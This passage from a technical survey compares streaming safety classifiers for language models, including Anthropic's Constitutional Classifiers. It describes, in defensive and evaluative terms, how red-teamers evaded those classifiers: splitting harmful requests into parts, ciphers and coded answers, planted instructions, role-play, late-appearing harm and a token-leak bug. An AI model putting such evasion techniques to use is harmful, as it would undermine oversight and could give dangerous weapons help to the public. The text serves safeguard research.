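The Streaming Content Monitor learns from these word labels and from the label of the whole answer. Training also penalises it for judging an answer harmful without judging any of its tokens harmful. On FineHarm, its largest version had an average F1 of 97.5 across harmful and harmless answers, compared with 92.8 for the same base model judging complete answers. It stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens on average. At that rate, a user would already have seen 90 tokens of a 500-token answer if the service displayed the text immediately.

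The monitor did worse on other data. In *PGuard*'s tests, the monitor's F1 for harmful answers was 97.3 on FineHarm but averaged 78.2 over eight sets. It also flagged 9.1% of the harmless WildChat answers, compared with 1.9% for Qwen3Guard's streaming version. Its high scores on FineHarm may partly come from learning patterns specific to that dataset.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ADTGuard*, avoid labelling tokens. Their guard starts by treating every token of a harmful answer as harmful, then uses its own scores to work out where the harm begins. After each pass through the training data, the software looks at where the scores rose. Suppose the guard gave four tokens of a harmful answer scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Counting only the rises and scaling them to add up to 1 gives a running total of 0.11, 0.11, 0.67 and 1. The new training target for each token is

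target = β + (1 − β) × running total

where β starts at 1 and falls during training. At β = 0.5, the four targets are 0.56, 0.56, 0.83 and 1. The early tokens gradually stop counting as harmful, while the end of the answer keeps its label. This is much cheaper than having other models write continuations, but if the guard misjudges where the harm begins, the next pass may reinforce the mistake.

ADTGuard reads the activations of the model it protects and chooses which layers to read at each token. It adds about 15.6 million parameters to a model of 8 billion. It checks each token before releasing it, so the token that triggers the stop never reaches the user, although earlier ones do. Wei and colleagues report that it matches or beats earlier guards on five test sets, with a competitive delay per token. But they trained a separate detector for each combination of model and data set, so these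 results don't show how well one detector would perform on unfamiliar traffic.

### Judging sentences

In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that single tokens carry too little meaning for stable decisions. SentGuard collects tokens in a buffer until it reaches punctuation, then judges the request together with the whole answer up to that point. The user sees the buffered text only if it passes.

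While SentGuard checks one piece, the model writes the next, which avoids most of the delay. In the test, an average answer had 160 tokens in 16 pieces, and each check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing the model for every check would add 576 milliseconds. With the overlap, only the last check adds to the wait, as long as the model takes more than 36 milliseconds to write a piece. At 320 tokens per second, the model takes less time than that, and the added delay rises to about 103 milliseconds. The user also sees nothing until the first piece is complete.

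To train the guard, Yu and colleagues built StreamSafe, a set of 62,000 complete and partial conversations with labels for the text so far. Many of the partial ones stop close to the point where an answer becomes harmful. On WildGuardTest, a standard set of requests and answers, the guard flagged 61% of harmful answers within two sentences when trained only on complete answers. Adding partial ones to the training data raised this to 89%.

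Across five test sets, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences. It also flagged 7.4% of harmless answers at some point, and 15.2% on one of the sets, which is a lot for a service whose users mostly ask harmless questions. When SentGuard stopped a harmful answer, the model had written between 4.7% and 26.7% of it, depending on the set. The user sees less than that, because the flagged sentence is still in the buffer. But the user does see any harmful sentences that SentGuard missed before that one.

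### Forecasting the rest of the answer

The guards above mostly check whether the text so far is harmful. StreamGuard, introduced in *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026), instead estimates how harmful the finished answer is likely to be. An answer that begins "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet, but most continuations would.

To make the training targets, the researchers cut harmful answers off at many points and had four language models write four continuations each. Qwen3Guard's whole-answer version scored the 16 results from 0 to 1, and the average became the target:

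target = (score₁ + score₂ + … + score₁₆) / 16

If 12 continuations score 1 and 4 score 0, the target is 0.75. StreamGuard learns to predict this number from the request and the text so far, so it doesn't generate any continuations when in use. In timing tests of several streaming guards, including StreamGuard, each decision took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds, less time than the protected model took to generate a token.

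Kavumba and colleagues tested StreamGuard on the 813 harmful answers the Qwen team had used. The 8-billion-parameter version flagged 92.6% by the end of the first unsafe sentence and 2.5% later, and missed 4.9%. For Qwen3Guard's streaming version of the same size, the figures were 89.9%, 2.2% and 7.9%. On harmless answers with alarming vocabulary, their false positive rates were 4.5% and 4.6%.

Many papers use Qwen3Guard as a baseline, so we can roughly compare the other guards by their results against it. In the table below, the first two rows come from *PGuard*, and each of the other rows comes from the paper that introduced that guard.

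| Guard | What it judges | Measure | Result | Qwen3Guard streaming, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor | Tokens | F1 on eight sets | 78.2 | 83.0 |
| PGuard, moving averages | Every tenth token | F1 on eight sets | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| SentGuard | Sentences | Harmful answers flagged within two sentences | 90.5% | 69.6% |
| SentGuard | Sentences | Harmless answers flagged at any point | 7.4% | 9.3% |
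| StreamGuard | Likely continuations | F1 on six sets | 81.9 | 80.4 |
| StreamGuard | Likely continuations | Harmful answers missed | 4.9% | 7.9% |

Each team's guard beats Qwen3Guard in that team's own tests, which is a reason for some caution. PGuard's higher F1 comes with more false alarms on sensitive subjects. On two sets of harmless but alarming questions, it flagged 4.5% of answers, ten times as many as Qwen3Guard. StreamGuard's lead is smaller against Qwen3Guard's 4-billion-parameter version, which did better than the larger one, with an F1 of 81.0 and 6.3% of harmful answers missed. PGuard's main advantage may be that it adds little computation, because it reuses the protected model's computations instead of running a second model. It reduced the output speed of a 122-billion-parameter model by at most 2.3%.

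### When the beginning looks harmless

A guard that stops an answer early has to judge it without knowing how it ends. Li and colleagues describe an answer that first explains that poaching is illegal and harms local communities, then gives a step-by-step guide for readers determined to do it anyway. A guard that judged only the opening would pass it. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and stop a safe answer, such as one that mentions how people overdose before explaining how to prevent it. Waiting for the full answer would settle both cases, but if the service shows the text immediately, the user reads the poaching guide while the guard waits.

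Forecasting helps only if the text so far contains some sign of what comes next. Suppose 100 answers to the same request begin with the same 50 tokens, and 30 of them later turn harmful. Even a perfect forecaster has to give all of them a score of 0.3, because at that point they are identical. A guard with a threshold of 0.5 lets all 100 continue, while a threshold of 0.25 makes it stop all 100, including 70 false alarms. The operator can use the score to weigh the harm of missed answers against the harm of false alarms, but not to tell which 30 answers will turn harmful. Kavumba and colleagues accept this limit, since their method gives a low target to an opening that usually leads to a harmless answer, even if that particular answer became harmful.

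The forecast also depends on which models write the continuations. When Kavumba and colleagues used only a Llama model, StreamGuard flagged 93.8% of the harmful answers on time, compared with 85.9% when they used only a Qwen model. If the protected model has been jailbroken, it may continue a harmless opening quite differently from either. Because Qwen3Guard scored the continuations, StreamGuard will tend to miss the harmful content that Qwen3Guard misses.

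The choice of how to combine the 16 scores had much the same effect as moving a threshold. Taking the highest score instead of the average raised the on-time share from 92.6% to 95.1%, but also raised false positives on harmless answers from 4.5% to 6.8%. Taking the lowest reduced false positives to 4.1% and the on-time share to 82.5%. Forecasting improved somewhat on Qwen3Guard's results, but the trade-off between stopping harmful answers early and wrongly stopping harmless ones remained.

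*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses forecasting to cancel false alarms. When a small streaming version of Qwen3Guard flags a token, a second module summarizes what probably comes next, reasons about the whole, and gives its own verdict. The software blocks the answer only if this module agrees with the flag. In tests with GPT-4o as the protected model, the second check reduced wrongful blocks on sensitive but harmless material from 28.7% to 7.2%. The jailbreak success rate rose slightly, from 12.0% to 12.5%, as expected, because a check that runs only after a flag can remove flags but not add them. The second module may write up to 1,024 tokens before it decides, while the protected model keeps writing. Unless the service holds the text back, the user could read a good deal of a harmful answer before the guard reaches a verdict.

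Current tests show little about how guards handle answers that turn harmful late. Of the 813 harmful answers that the Qwen team and Kavumba and colleagues used, 91% are unsafe from the first sentence. Only about 73 require the guard to let harmless text pass before it acts. *PGuard* reports that when its guard detects a harmful answer, it flags it within the first 10% of the tokens 86.3% of the time. SentGuard's two-sentence measure counts any flag on a harmful answer, even one raised before the harm begins.

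All of these guards can use the request as well as the answer, so a guard could score well by recognising a dangerous request and noticing that the model has not refused it. This is useful in practice and a good reason to judge the two together, but detecting when a long answer turns harmful is a different skill. These figures don't show how the guards would perform against an attacker who deliberately puts the harmful part late in the answer. PGuard's developers say they tested it only on fixed sets of jailbreaks, and that role-play and fictional framing might get past it.

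A service can also hold back the whole answer until the guard has read all of it. At 80 tokens per second, the user waits two seconds for a 160-token answer and 25 seconds for a 2,000-token one. Few people would accept a 25-second wait for a recipe, but the delay is reasonable when the request concerns dangerous pathogens. A service could therefore stream most answers and hold back only those to sensitive requests, if it can recognise such requests before the model starts to answer.

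## Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, 2025

In early 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes pairs of classifiers trained to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This is a much narrower target than that of most streaming guards, which look for many kinds of harm at once. One classifier in each pair reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it. Either can block the exchange.

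The classifiers were meant mainly to stop universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a single way of prompting that gets detailed answers to most questions in a domain. Making one of these weapons takes many steps, and a novice would need reliable help with nearly all of them because they can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

### From written rules to training examples

The system starts from a list of rules in plain English, which Anthropic calls a constitution. In the version for chemical weapons, the forbidden list covers acquiring, producing and delivering the most dangerous agents, and evading the controls on them. The permitted list includes school chemistry, common medicines and the chemistry of cooking.

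The permitted list also includes counterfeiting money, writing ransomware and planning an assassination. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to help with these either, but it leaves them to the model's training and other safeguards. These gaps are deliberate and let the classifiers specialise.

The developers turn the rules into training data as follows:

1. A version of Claude trained to be helpful but not to refuse writes requests on every topic in both lists, and then answers them.
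2. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. Software produces variants of the remaining texts by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. The developers add ordinary, harmless requests and answers.

If a new threat appears, developers can change the rules and generate new examples without collecting and labelling texts by hand. Training on examples from the permitted list improved robustness to jailbreaks by over 40%, probably because a classifier that recognises harmless chemistry can have a lower threshold for blocking without blocking that chemistry too.

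### Training the answer classifier

The answer classifier is a language model with an added output that estimates, at every token, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If this estimate exceeds a threshold, the software stops the answer.

In the tests, a classifier that generated its verdict as a word was more accurate than one that used an added output. Sharma and colleagues used the first design for requests but chose the added output for answers because it made streaming simpler.

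Training minimises this loss:

loss = λ × L_next + Σₖ BCE(y, pₖ)

Here y is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and pₖ is the classifier's score after k tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −ln pₖ for a harmful answer and −ln(1 − pₖ) for a harmless one, so it is large when the score is far from y. L_next measures how well the model still predicts the next token. Including it, with weight λ, helps keep the model from overfitting to the classification task.

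Every token has the label of the whole answer, so the classifier learns to forecast how the answer will turn out, as StreamGuard does.

This loss doesn't quite match how the guard works in use, where a single high score ends the answer regardless of later scores. Suppose a harmless answer has four tokens with scores of 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. The second part of the loss is 1.23. If each score is replaced by the highest so far, giving 0.1, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, this part of the loss rises to 2.85. Training with this change therefore penalizes stray high scores more heavily.

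Using the highest score from the start can make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token then affects what the classifier learns. Sharma and colleagues therefore blend the two:

pₖ = (1 − ω) × score at token k + ω × highest score so far

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

Anthropic chose the pair of thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives within set limits. For example, the guard could add at most 0.5 percentage points of false positives on longer WildChat conversations. With this method, Anthropic didn't have to decide explicitly how many wrong refusals to accept to block one more weapon recipe, although any such limit implies an answer.

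### Three tests of different systems

Anthropic's best-known results come from three tests, which did not all use the same system.

| Test | Model under guard | Classifiers cover | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited red-teaming | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 version | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours |
| Automated test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | Chemical weapons | Jailbreak success fell from 86% to 4.4% |
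| Public challenge, February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Chemical weapons | One universal jailbreak |

### Red-teaming the prototype

Anthropic invited 405 people to red-team a prototype, which means trying to defeat it so that it can be improved. About 183 actively participated. They had to find a jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about weapons, and could earn up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The usual figure of "over 3,000 hours" reflects the low end of that range.

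Participants submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail of an unguarded model's to count. When an answer needed similar detail to the unguarded model's, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

One report seemed to succeed only because a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged the answer. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the error.

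Many of the better reports exploited the grading. Some participants softened the question until it was barely harmful, and others got answers so long that they matched the marking scheme by volume.

The prototype's main weakness was that it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A system that blocks this much should be hard to jailbreak, but it is too restrictive for a commercial chatbot.

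Sharma and colleagues later ran a sample of the participants' prompts through different combinations of safeguards. The model gave harmful answers to about 14% of them with ordinary safety training alone, 2% with the request classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. Improved classifiers did better still and refused about 1.7% of traffic. But participants had written those prompts to beat the prototype, so the test shows only that the improved system resists old attacks.

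Sharma and colleagues also estimated how much partial answers would help an attacker. They assume that a weapon takes a fixed number of steps, all of which must succeed, and that each step succeeds 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with half the detail. Their most successful participant got full detail on six questions out of ten. If an attacker gets full detail on 60% of steps and half on the rest, the chance of success per step is

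0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

If the weapon takes 50 steps, the guard reduces the chance of completing it from about 8% to about two in a million. If it takes five steps, the chance falls only from 77% to 27%. The large reduction requires many steps and an attacker who never retries a failed one. Sharma and colleagues therefore present the model as an illustration.

### The automated test and the costs

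For the automated test, Anthropic trained new classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, and expanded the list of permitted content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the research, reports that 86% of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts succeeded against Claude without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them.

These figures describe a fixed set of prompts, but a real attacker can keep trying. At a success rate of 4.4%, 20 independent attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. But a single success is much less useful than a universal jailbreak, and no single way of transforming the prompts got answers to all ten questions in this test.

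The classifiers also usually stopped answers in time. In a separate check of 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, 117 already contained harmful information when the answer classifier stopped them.

The well-known figures on the classifiers' drawbacks describe this improved system, not the prototype. Adding the classifiers raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai conversations by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 more refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to rule out chance.

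The classifiers block harmless requests from people who work with chemistry more often than average. In a sample of harmless conversations about chemistry, the model alone refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. They also flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, compared with 1.5% of chemistry questions in an easier set. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers, which cost more to run, generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness.

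Sharma and colleagues estimated that the improved system added 23.7% to the cost of computation. They based this on the prices of Anthropic's models and the length of real conversations, which averaged about 19,300 input tokens and 600 output tokens. Input therefore made up about 97% of the text the classifiers processed. The estimate assumes that the answer classifier processes each finished answer once, which should cost about the same as checking the answer as it streams.

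### The public challenge

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Almost 14,000 people tried, but only 339 got past at least one question. Those 339 spent a combined total of about 3,700 hours on the challenge.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did afterward. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and another a nearly universal one. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

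According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the four skilled participants who broke the guard each needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. Participants who already had answers to seven questions still needed at least three more hours for the last one.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally update them after discovering a jailbreak. But a real attacker can spend more than a week.

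The successful answers were usually less detailed than an unguarded model's. Their average score was lower on seven of the eight questions, for example 6.0 compared with 9.6 on the sixth. This is partly because participants moved on once they reached the pass mark, so the scores don't show how much detail they could have got.

In May 2025, Anthropic was preparing classifiers for its products that were smaller than the ones in the challenge and had a lower target for false positives. Anthropic warned in its safeguards report that they might therefore be less robust, so the challenge results do not directly apply to them.

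Anthropic planned to make up for some of this by retraining quickly. In a test, it took attacks from the first half of the earlier red-teaming, had a language model write variations on them, and trained a classifier on the results. The success rate of attacks from the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes, though testing and release could take days. The new classifier also blocked 21.5% of harmless questions in advanced biology, up from 17.9%.

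### What the government institutes contributed

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute tested several versions of the classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both before and after release. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they could use unreleased classifiers, models with no safeguards, internal documents on known weaknesses, and the classifiers' scores in real time. With the scores, a tester can see how close a blocked prompt came to getting through, while an outsider normally sees only whether it was blocked.

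The institutes found that planted instructions could mislead early classifiers, and that ciphers and other disguises could hide harmful content. They also found universal jailbreaks, including one they developed with an automated system that repeatedly improved a weaker attack. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses individually, but it redesigned the safeguard in response to one universal jailbreak because a patch would not have stopped similar attacks.

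Most of these details come from Anthropic, but the institutes' own brief statements are consistent with its account. *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, confirms that the work led to concrete security improvements. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also confirms that its testers had access to non-public tools and details of the safeguards.

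The UK AI Security Institute also compared safeguards across developers and found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Finding one for biological misuse took 40 times as much expert time in one model as in another released only six months earlier, so a good safeguard can make an attack take much longer even if it can't prevent it.

### Why reading the answer alone was not enough

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two broad weaknesses of the first system. Attackers could split harmful content into parts that each looked harmless, or get the model to write an answer whose meaning was clear only when read with the request.

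The second weakness comes from dividing the work between two classifiers. The request classifier decides before there is an answer, and the answer classifier never receives the request. An answer that reads like ordinary text on a harmless subject should get a low score when judged alone, so lowering the threshold would not close this gap in coverage. The request classifier was supposed to help by blocking attempts to set up a code, but a well-disguised attempt could get past it.

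Anthropic's answer was an exchange classifier, which reads the request and the answer together.

### What disguise costs the attacker

A model that has to decode a disguised request and disguise its answer may also do worse at the task itself. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. They tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in graduate-level science. The model scored 74.2% without an attack, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other.

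Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The first attack therefore removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half.

This loss is a partial defence, because an attacker who gets past the classifiers may receive wrong answers, and a novice can't easily tell which ones are wrong. Anthropic's safeguards report describes a trial of this with 24 people who had scientific backgrounds but no experience in biology. They had to plan how to obtain a dangerous virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a guarded model with a working jailbreak.

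The group with the jailbreak had an extra day because of technical problems, but did only about as well as the group with internet search. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both. With eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak. It also tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks reduce a model's abilities as much.

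The difference between 32.3% and 49% is concerning because it shows that the loss of ability depends on the disguise. Attackers can try several disguises and keep the one that reduces the model's ability least, so the smallest loss among disguises that get past the guard matters more than the average. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find disguises that preserve more of the model's ability. Neither of the two attacks they measured even used answers that make sense only when read with the request.

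Jailbreaks also reduce performance less in stronger models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, on five Claude models with five sets of science questions. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Claude Opus 4.6, thinking for as long as it could, lost 7.7%. One reason is that stronger models are better at decoding disguised requests.

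Across all the models, the average loss was larger on GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of reasoning (21.8%), than on a biology test that mostly requires recall (12.0%). The GPQA results for Opus 4 may therefore overstate the protection against someone who only needs facts. The loss may be larger on long tasks. In a preliminary experiment, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost an average of 40% on an agentic task.

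But the most effective jailbreak in the study reduced Opus 4.6's scores by only 2%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks to meaningfully reduce a model's abilities when they argue that it is safe to release.

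## Judging the answer with the question: Constitutional Classifiers++, 2026

Anthropic published its redesigned guard in January 2026. Cunningham and colleagues developed it through three systems and had people attack each one. The first used only the exchange classifier, which worked better than the old pair of classifiers but took 50% more compute to run. The second reduced the compute by putting a lighter classifier in front of the exchange classifier, and the third reduced it further by replacing the lighter classifier with a probe.

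### One classifier for both sides

An exchange classifier starts by judging the user's request alone. As the model writes its answer, the classifier reads each new batch of tokens in the context of the whole preceding conversation. Like other streaming guards, it reuses its earlier computations.

This should help against both weaknesses of the old pair. When an attacker splits up a harmful request, the model often puts the parts back together in its answer, which the old request classifier had no access to. When the answer is in code, the exchange classifier can also read the instruction that set up the code.

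Anthropic could reuse its request classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5, because it also worked on whole exchanges. The old answer classifier was a smaller model, so using the Haiku-sized one for everything increased the compute required by 50%. Cunningham and colleagues dropped the answer classifier, although a developer could run both.

The red-teamers tried to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn at least $25,000 for the best attacks. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it answered at least six of the eight with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The red-teamers found 13 such attacks in 695,000 queries against the old pair of classifiers, and two in 226,000 queries against the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 answered all eight questions and took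 an average of 27 hours to find, by the red-teamers' own estimates. One of the two against the exchange classifier answered all eight, and took 100 hours to find.

### A cheap first look

Very few exchanges have anything to do with weapons, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes most of the compute. The second system was therefore a cascade. A small classifier checked every exchange and escalated suspicious ones to a classifier about three times its size, which Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5.

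The first stage escalated about 10% of traffic. A false positive at this stage only leads to a second check, which the user may never notice, whereas a guard that refused 10% of exchanges would be useless. Misses matter more, because the second stage never receives what the first stage lets through. Suppose the first stage catches 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those. The cascade then catches about 93%, and no improvement to the second stage can raise that above 98%.

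The system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Most of the saving came from the newer classifier and a more efficient pipeline, which cut compute by a factor of three even without a first stage. The cascade itself accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

The first stage also still used a lot of compute. If one check by the large classifier takes 1 unit of compute, screening an exchange takes about 0.33, and the second stage adds an average of 0.1 because it runs on only a tenth of the traffic. Screening therefore accounts for about 77% of the total, so reducing the total much further required a first stage that used far less compute.

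### A probe inside the model

When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. These are the model's activations. The model needs them to choose its next token, so a guard can use them at almost no extra cost. Anthropic's probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

zₜ = W · ψₜ + b

pₜ = 1 / (1 + exp(−zₜ))

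Here ψₜ contains the activations from every layer at token t, W contains the weights, and b is a constant. The sum zₜ is the probe's logit, and the second line turns it into pₜ, the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. The activations at each token depend on all the text before it, so the probe's estimate also depends on the request.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

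A probe's logit can jump at a single odd token. During training, the software therefore averages the logits of the last 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Of the window sizes tested, about 16 tokens worked best. At runtime, the software switches to an exponential moving average, which mixes each new logit with the previous average, so it only has to store one number instead of 16.

The training labels apply to whole exchanges, which causes a problem when harm begins late. Suppose two exchanges start with the same harmless text, and only one of them turns harmful. A loss that counts every token equally pushes the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the shared opening. For a forecaster such as StreamGuard, that is the right answer. Anthropic wanted its probe to rate the opening as harmless and react when the harm appears, so it weighted the loss:

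loss = Σₜ wₜ × BCE(y, pₜ), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ / τ)

BCE is the same as in the 2025 loss, but y is now the label of the whole exchange, and pₜ comes from the averaged logit z̄ₜ. The weights are a softmax over positions in the text, with a temperature τ that Anthropic set to 1, so the tokens the probe scores as most harmful get the largest weights.

For example, if an exchange has only three positions, with averaged logits of −3, −3 and 2, their weights are about 0.007, 0.007 and 0.987. The table compares the resulting loss with one that weights the three positions equally.

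| True label | Equal weights | Softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.07 | 0.17 |
| Harmless | 0.74 | 2.10 |

If the exchange is harmful, the two low scores before the final high one were appropriate, and the weighted loss hardly penalises them. If it is harmless, the high score at the end was a false alarm that would have stopped the answer, and the weighted loss penalises it almost three times as heavily. The probe can't avoid the loss by scoring everything low, because the weights always add up to 1. For example, a harmful exchange with a logit of −3 throughout has a loss of 3.05.

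The 2025 classifiers used the highest token score so far for a similar purpose, but the softmax spreads the learning over all high-scoring tokens instead of only the highest. The new loss did better than the old one in Anthropic's tests, and it worked best with the 16-token average.

Those tests used about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, with every classifier set to the same false positive rate. The attack success rate was about 1.4% with a probe that read every layer, and higher with probes that read fewer. The every-layer probe did better than the cascade's small first-stage classifier and almost as well as the classifier made from Haiku 4.5, though it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

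The comparison may favour the probe a little. If the red-teamers were trying to get past classifiers that read text, their best attacks would exploit the weaknesses of those classifiers, and nobody had yet had a chance to look for weaknesses in the probe. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, argues that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its output, but a fixed set of old attacks can't test that claim.

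### One exchange through both stages

The final system uses the probe as its first stage and the Haiku 4.5 classifier as its second. For exchanges that reach the second stage, the software combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose the probe escalates an exchange when its smoothed logit rises above −1, and the guard refuses when the final score is above 0. These thresholds and the scores below are invented. A user sets up a code in which everyday words stand for chemicals, then asks a question in that code. The probe's logit is −3 while the model reads the setup. The logit rises to 1 as the model begins to answer, so the software sends the conversation so far to the classifier, which returns a logit of 2. The final score is 0.55 + 0.90 = 1.45, so the guard stops the answer.

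Now suppose a student asks why some pesticides are poisonous to people. The probe's logit again reaches 1, but the classifier returns −4. The final score is 0.55 − 1.80 = −1.25, so the model continues generating its answer.

The classifier's score can't always override the probe's. If the probe's logit is 3 and the classifier's is −2, the final score is 0.75 and the guard refuses, although the larger model rated the exchange as harmless. This makes sense if each detects things the other misses. The probe and the Haiku classifier ranked the red-teaming exchanges less similarly than the two text classifiers did, and combining the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights for each pair on the same exchanges they used to measure it, which makes the results look slightly too good, but equal weights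 did nearly as well.

Anthropic ran the final system on real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 in a shadow deployment, where a guard scores traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which cleared more than 99% of what it received. The system as a whole flagged 0.05% of traffic, which would mean about 500 refusals per million exchanges.

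Anthropic puts the extra computation at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

### Two ways of choosing a threshold

Comparing two classifiers is fair only at the same false positive rate. For most of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set each threshold so that the classifier flagged 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of ordinary chats. Almost nobody in it is asking about weapons of mass destruction, so nearly all of those flags should be false.

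Cunningham and colleagues needed different methods to set the thresholds for the cascade's two stages. The second stage can refuse a user, so they set its threshold using ordinary traffic, again at a 0.1% flag rate on WildChat when the stage ran alone. Because the first stage only escalates, they used attacks to set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from Anthropic's internal red-teaming, and accepted that it would also flag 10% of traffic.

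The 0.1% figure, like the limits Anthropic set in 2025, does not depend on how bad a miss would be. That is sensible for comparing designs, but Anthropic later chose a deliberately strict threshold for a product, Claude Fable 5.

### Did each system improve on the last?

Cunningham and colleagues compare the four systems on cost, robustness and refusals. The cost column takes the old pair of classifiers as 100.

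| System | Relative computation | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per thousand queries | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

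The reduction in compute is large and hard to doubt. The robustness figures are much less certain because they rest on so few discoveries. At the first system's rate, the red-teamers would have found about four vulnerabilities each in the exchange classifier and the final system. They found two in the exchange classifier and one in the final system. If neither system were any better than the first, counts that low would occur by chance about 25% of the time for the exchange classifier and 15% for the final system. One more discovery would have raised the final system's rate to 0.0101, the second highest in the table.

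Pooling the three later systems, which all judge the answer together with the request, gives a stronger result. They had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the first system's rate. A gap that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that judging the answer with the request helps, but the counts can't establish which of the three systems is the most robust. The calculation also treats each query as an independent attempt, while a real red-teamer may use thousands of queries on one idea.

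The tests also used different models. The first system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two Claude Opus 4, and the last Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the change from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 matters little, because the 2025 research found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. Even so, a model that refuses more on its own makes the system guarding it look better.

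For the last two systems, Anthropic also changed the terms of the bounty:

- It raised the top reward to $35,000, and paid more for universal attacks and less for partial ones.
- It replaced four of the eight questions, and gave the old ones to the red-teamers for practice, along with the marking schemes.
- It stopped charging queries against a limited credit.

Practice material should make attacks easier to find. Free queries could lower the rate per thousand queries even if the guard stays the same, because people send more of them. Lower rewards for partial attacks could also reduce the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found, since an attack that answers six questions counts as one but earns less than before. The published figures are not enough to determine the net effect.

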